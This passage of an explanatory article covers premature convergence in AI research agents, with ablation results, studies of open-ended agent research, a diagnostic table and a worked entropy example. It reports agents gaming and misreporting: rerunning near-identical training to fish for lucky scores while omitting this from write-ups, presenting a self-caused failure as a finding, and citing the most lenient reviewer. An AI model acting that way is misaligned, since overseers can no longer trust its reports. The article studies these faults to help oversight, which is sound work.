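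The remedy, Diversity-Aware Proposal Sampling, makes three changes to the loop. The agent drafts several candidate edits at a time, and the system favours those from categories that have been rare among recent acceptances. The system also stores the last 200 accepted descriptions and blocks candidates that mean nearly the same thing as any of them. Finally, if an audit finds too large a gap between in-loop and audited gains, a gate restores the last version of the code with an acceptable gap, and the system notifies the agent of the failure without showing it any scores.

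He and colleagues tested the parts separately and together. The table gives averages over the four tasks at iteration 300, with the loss of clusters counted from iteration 60.

| Set-up | Audited gain as a share of in-loop gain | Clusters lost | In-loop gain, ordinary loop = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loop | 44% | 68% | 100 |
| Category weighting only | 58% | 46% | 99 |
| Memory only | 61% | 39% | 98 |
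| Audit gate only | 67% | 55% | 95 |
| Weighting and memory | 71% | 28% | 99 |
| All three | 79% | 21% | 98 |

The audit gate helped gains carry over more than any other single component, but it left most of the narrowing in place. Weighting and memory together helped gains carry over more than the gate did and also reduced narrowing more, without using the audit metric. This is good evidence that the narrowing helped cause the gap.

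The researchers predicted that blocking near-duplicates would reduce the narrowing only modestly and that category weighting would reduce it more, because only weighting changes which kinds of edit the agent favours. Contrary to their explanation, blocking worked better in the test. Its effect depended on the threshold: when the system blocked only almost identical descriptions, most of the benefit disappeared, and when it blocked too many, the in-loop gain fell.

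Because the gate used the audit metric, the audit was no longer a completely independent test. He and colleagues therefore kept a further dataset that no part of the system used. On that dataset, 74% of the in-loop gain carried over with the full remedy, compared with 41% for the ordinary loop. The remedy added about 1.4% to the running time.

Making the model's output more random, a common suggestion, had almost no effect. The problem also persisted over time. In a single run of 1,000 iterations on the instruction-tuning task, entropy fell to 0.94 in the ordinary loop but stayed at 1.63 with the remedy. Two other models and a different coding agent showed the same narrowing. These results all come from small models and short experiments, so nobody knows how far variety falls when each training run takes days.

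### Settling early in open-ended research

Open-ended research has no running score that can level off, so it is harder to notice when an agent settles too early. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished conference papers. Each agent had six days and $3,000 of model use, plus computing for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers graded the results 2 and 1 on a scale of 1 to 6.

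The agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering without help, and their first ideas resembled the human authors' own. But they rejected those ideas after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. They tried their most ambitious ideas first, so hasty rejection left them with the weakest. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration, saw some positive results from its first method after five hours, and dropped its other two methods untested. The second agent tried and rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then spent the remaining days on a paper arguing that what it had been asked to build could not work.

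Despite criticism, the agents never restarted the project, though they corrected individual experiments. Their own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds, and they responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. The most lenient of the outside AI reviewing tools recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited that verdict in their final reports.

Some of the paper's coauthors call this epistemic lock-in, while others blame a lack of creativity or poor judgment. It looks more like premature convergence than lock-in in Arthur's sense, because switching would have been easy. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, and they could have launched helpers with a fresh context at any time. The setup may have contributed, because it required a paper and gave the agents no way to report failure.

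A third run, with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different agent program, had most of the same faults but spent its whole budget in just over two days. So telling an agent to use more of its budget would not be enough. A minimum period of exploration may not work either if the agent can waive it. Kirgis and colleagues set a 48-hour minimum but let a helper agent end it early if it judged the exploration sufficient. Two questions are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers.

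Newer models behave similarly. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on the everyday work of the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of its employees. On research tasks, the models relied on first attempts and reused existing ideas. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a reason not to let an agent decide alone whether it has explored enough.

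*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round in which GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment and set the response limit too low for the tested models, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A second attempt with a higher limit would have exposed the error.

Agents can also give up on a direction they know to be good. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper. Fable 5.1 appeared to know the paper from training and began to implement its method, but abandoned it after several negative experiments. A working version of the method existed, so the problem was the agent's implementation. An overseer who saw only the log would have taken the negative results as evidence against the method itself.

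### Matching the sign to the cause

The table pairs each warning sign with a test that can distinguish between its likely causes. The table is inferred from these and the earlier studies, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

| Sign | Likely cause | Confirming test | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most edits repeat one or two types of idea | The agent's habits, or a rule that favours small, safe gains | Compare the types among all proposals with those among accepted edits | Favour neglected types if the proposals are narrow; allow longer trials if the rule is filtering them out |
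| Edits keep shrinking | A long conversation, or a solution near its peak | Give a fresh agent the same solution | Restart if its larger edits help; otherwise try a different starting point |
| In-loop gains pull away from held-out gains | Edits that fit only the in-loop metric | Remove recent edits one at a time and repeat the held-out evaluation | Return to the last version that improved on both |
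| The agent keeps testing the same candidates | Noise, a lack of new ideas, or fishing for a lucky score | Offer a list of untried candidates, and rerun the winner on new seeds | Keep supplying candidates, and count every rerun when judging a claim |
| Several agents produce similar designs | Shared results, shared training, or one large basin | Start two agents from different designs without contact | Delay sharing if they find something better |
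| Easy questions replace important ones | Each failure has trimmed the goal | Ask an outsider whether a perfect result would answer the original question | Return to that question with a stronger test, or report it as unanswered |
| A promising alternative stays undeveloped | Lock-in or a competency trap | Give the alternative its own tuning | Switch if enough budget remains |

Owen and Bye's study shows why repeated testing needs two checks. When Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol struggled to make progress, they reran nearly identical training runs so that random variation would raise their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". The transcripts show that both models recognised the effect on their scores, but their write-ups barely mentioned the reruns or left them out. The over-testing in Karim and Keon's simulated laboratory looked similar in a log, but a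 list of untried candidates reduced it. Such a list would not stop an agent from repeating runs to get a lucky score.

How much agents resemble each other depends partly on the model. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026), 6,749 scientists rated AI-generated ideas based on their own papers. Models that didn't reason before answering produced a narrow set of similar ideas, while reasoning models produced a wider range. But no model proposed, without prompting, that an effect might not exist, so an overseer may have to ask for such hypotheses. Adding agents doesn't guarantee new ideas. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a twelve-week experiment in which 936 agents from 35 laboratories checked results reliably when they ran the code, but came up with few new ideas.

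Agents can drift towards easier questions gradually. David Africa, a co-author of Kirgis et al. who graded the agents, observed that one agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one". Each step probably looked like a reasonable response to a failed test, so overseers have to compare new hypotheses with the original question rather than with the previous hypothesis.

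Safdar and Saadeldin suggest building variety into the loop before any sign of premature convergence appears. After every N hypotheses, the agent would have to try a mechanism it has never used, regardless of its estimated chance of success. It could also keep a few competing designs and divide its attempts among them. Safdar and Saadeldin present both ideas as hypotheses because they come from a single run.

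*An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026) describes another approach, in which the agent uses a stored model of one researcher's taste to make every choice of direction. This gives the agent guidance that doesn't depend on the score, but it could also make the entire run follow that researcher's earlier preferences. An overseer who tries it should have somebody else check the choices occasionally.

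### Two windows of twenty edits

Entropy gives the overseer a number for the first sign in the table. If a share pᵢ of the edits falls in category i, the entropy is

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i$$

Suppose she sorts accepted edits to a training script into five categories: optimizer, architecture, data, regularization and schedule. The first 20 edits include four of each, so every share is 0.2 and

$$H=-5\times 0.2\ln 0.2=\ln 5\approx 1.61$$

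Of the next 20, 16 change the schedule and one falls in each other category. Now

$$H=-0.8\ln 0.8-4\times 0.05\ln 0.05\approx 0.18+0.60=0.78$$

Raising e to the power of H gives an effective number of categories, which fell from 5 to about 2.2. In the instruction-tuning runs of He and colleagues, it fell from about 5.8 to 3.3. Nobody has established a danger level, and the result depends on how finely she divides the categories, so she should only compare windows that use the same categories.

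A drop this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. If the process still favoured no category, the entropy of a 20-edit window would be below about 1.35 only one time in twenty, and would almost never fall as low as 0.78. A fall from 1.61 to 1.45 would mean very little.

Before intervening, the overseer needs to know whether the agent's concentration on the schedule is still improving results. Suppose the first window lowered the in-loop loss by 0.010 and the held-out loss by 0.008. The second lowered the in-loop loss by 0.004 but the held-out loss by only 0.0005. That is within the noise, so the agent has stopped making progress that she can detect outside the loop. If the held-out loss had also fallen by 0.004, she could have let the agent continue with the schedule.

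Next she looks at the rejected proposals. Suppose the agent made 100 proposals during the second window, 85 of them about the schedule. The loop accepted 16 of those 85 (19%) and four of the other 15 (27%). The other categories did at least as well, although 15 attempts are too few to show that they did better. The agent is neglecting them without a good reason, so she should change what it proposes. If it had made 50 schedule proposals and 50 others, with the same numbers accepted, only 8% of the others would have succeeded, and she would instead have given those categories longer trials with their own tuning.

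Category weighting alone may not be enough. With He and colleagues' settings, a candidate's weight is one divided by its category's recent share, so a schedule edit has a weight of 1.25 and an edit from any other category has a weight of 20. If the agent drafts eight candidates and only one is not a schedule edit, the system picks that one 70% of the time. But if each draft has an 80% chance of being a schedule edit, all eight will be schedule edits about one time in six, and the weights then make no difference.

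She therefore returns to the best script from the first window and gives it to a fresh agent, with a limit of five schedule edits in the next 20 attempts. If the held-out loss starts to fall again, the earlier agent had converged too soon, and she keeps the limit. If it doesn't, she starts three short runs from different architectures, each tuned separately. She can stop the search if all three finish close to the current script's held-out loss and none is still improving.
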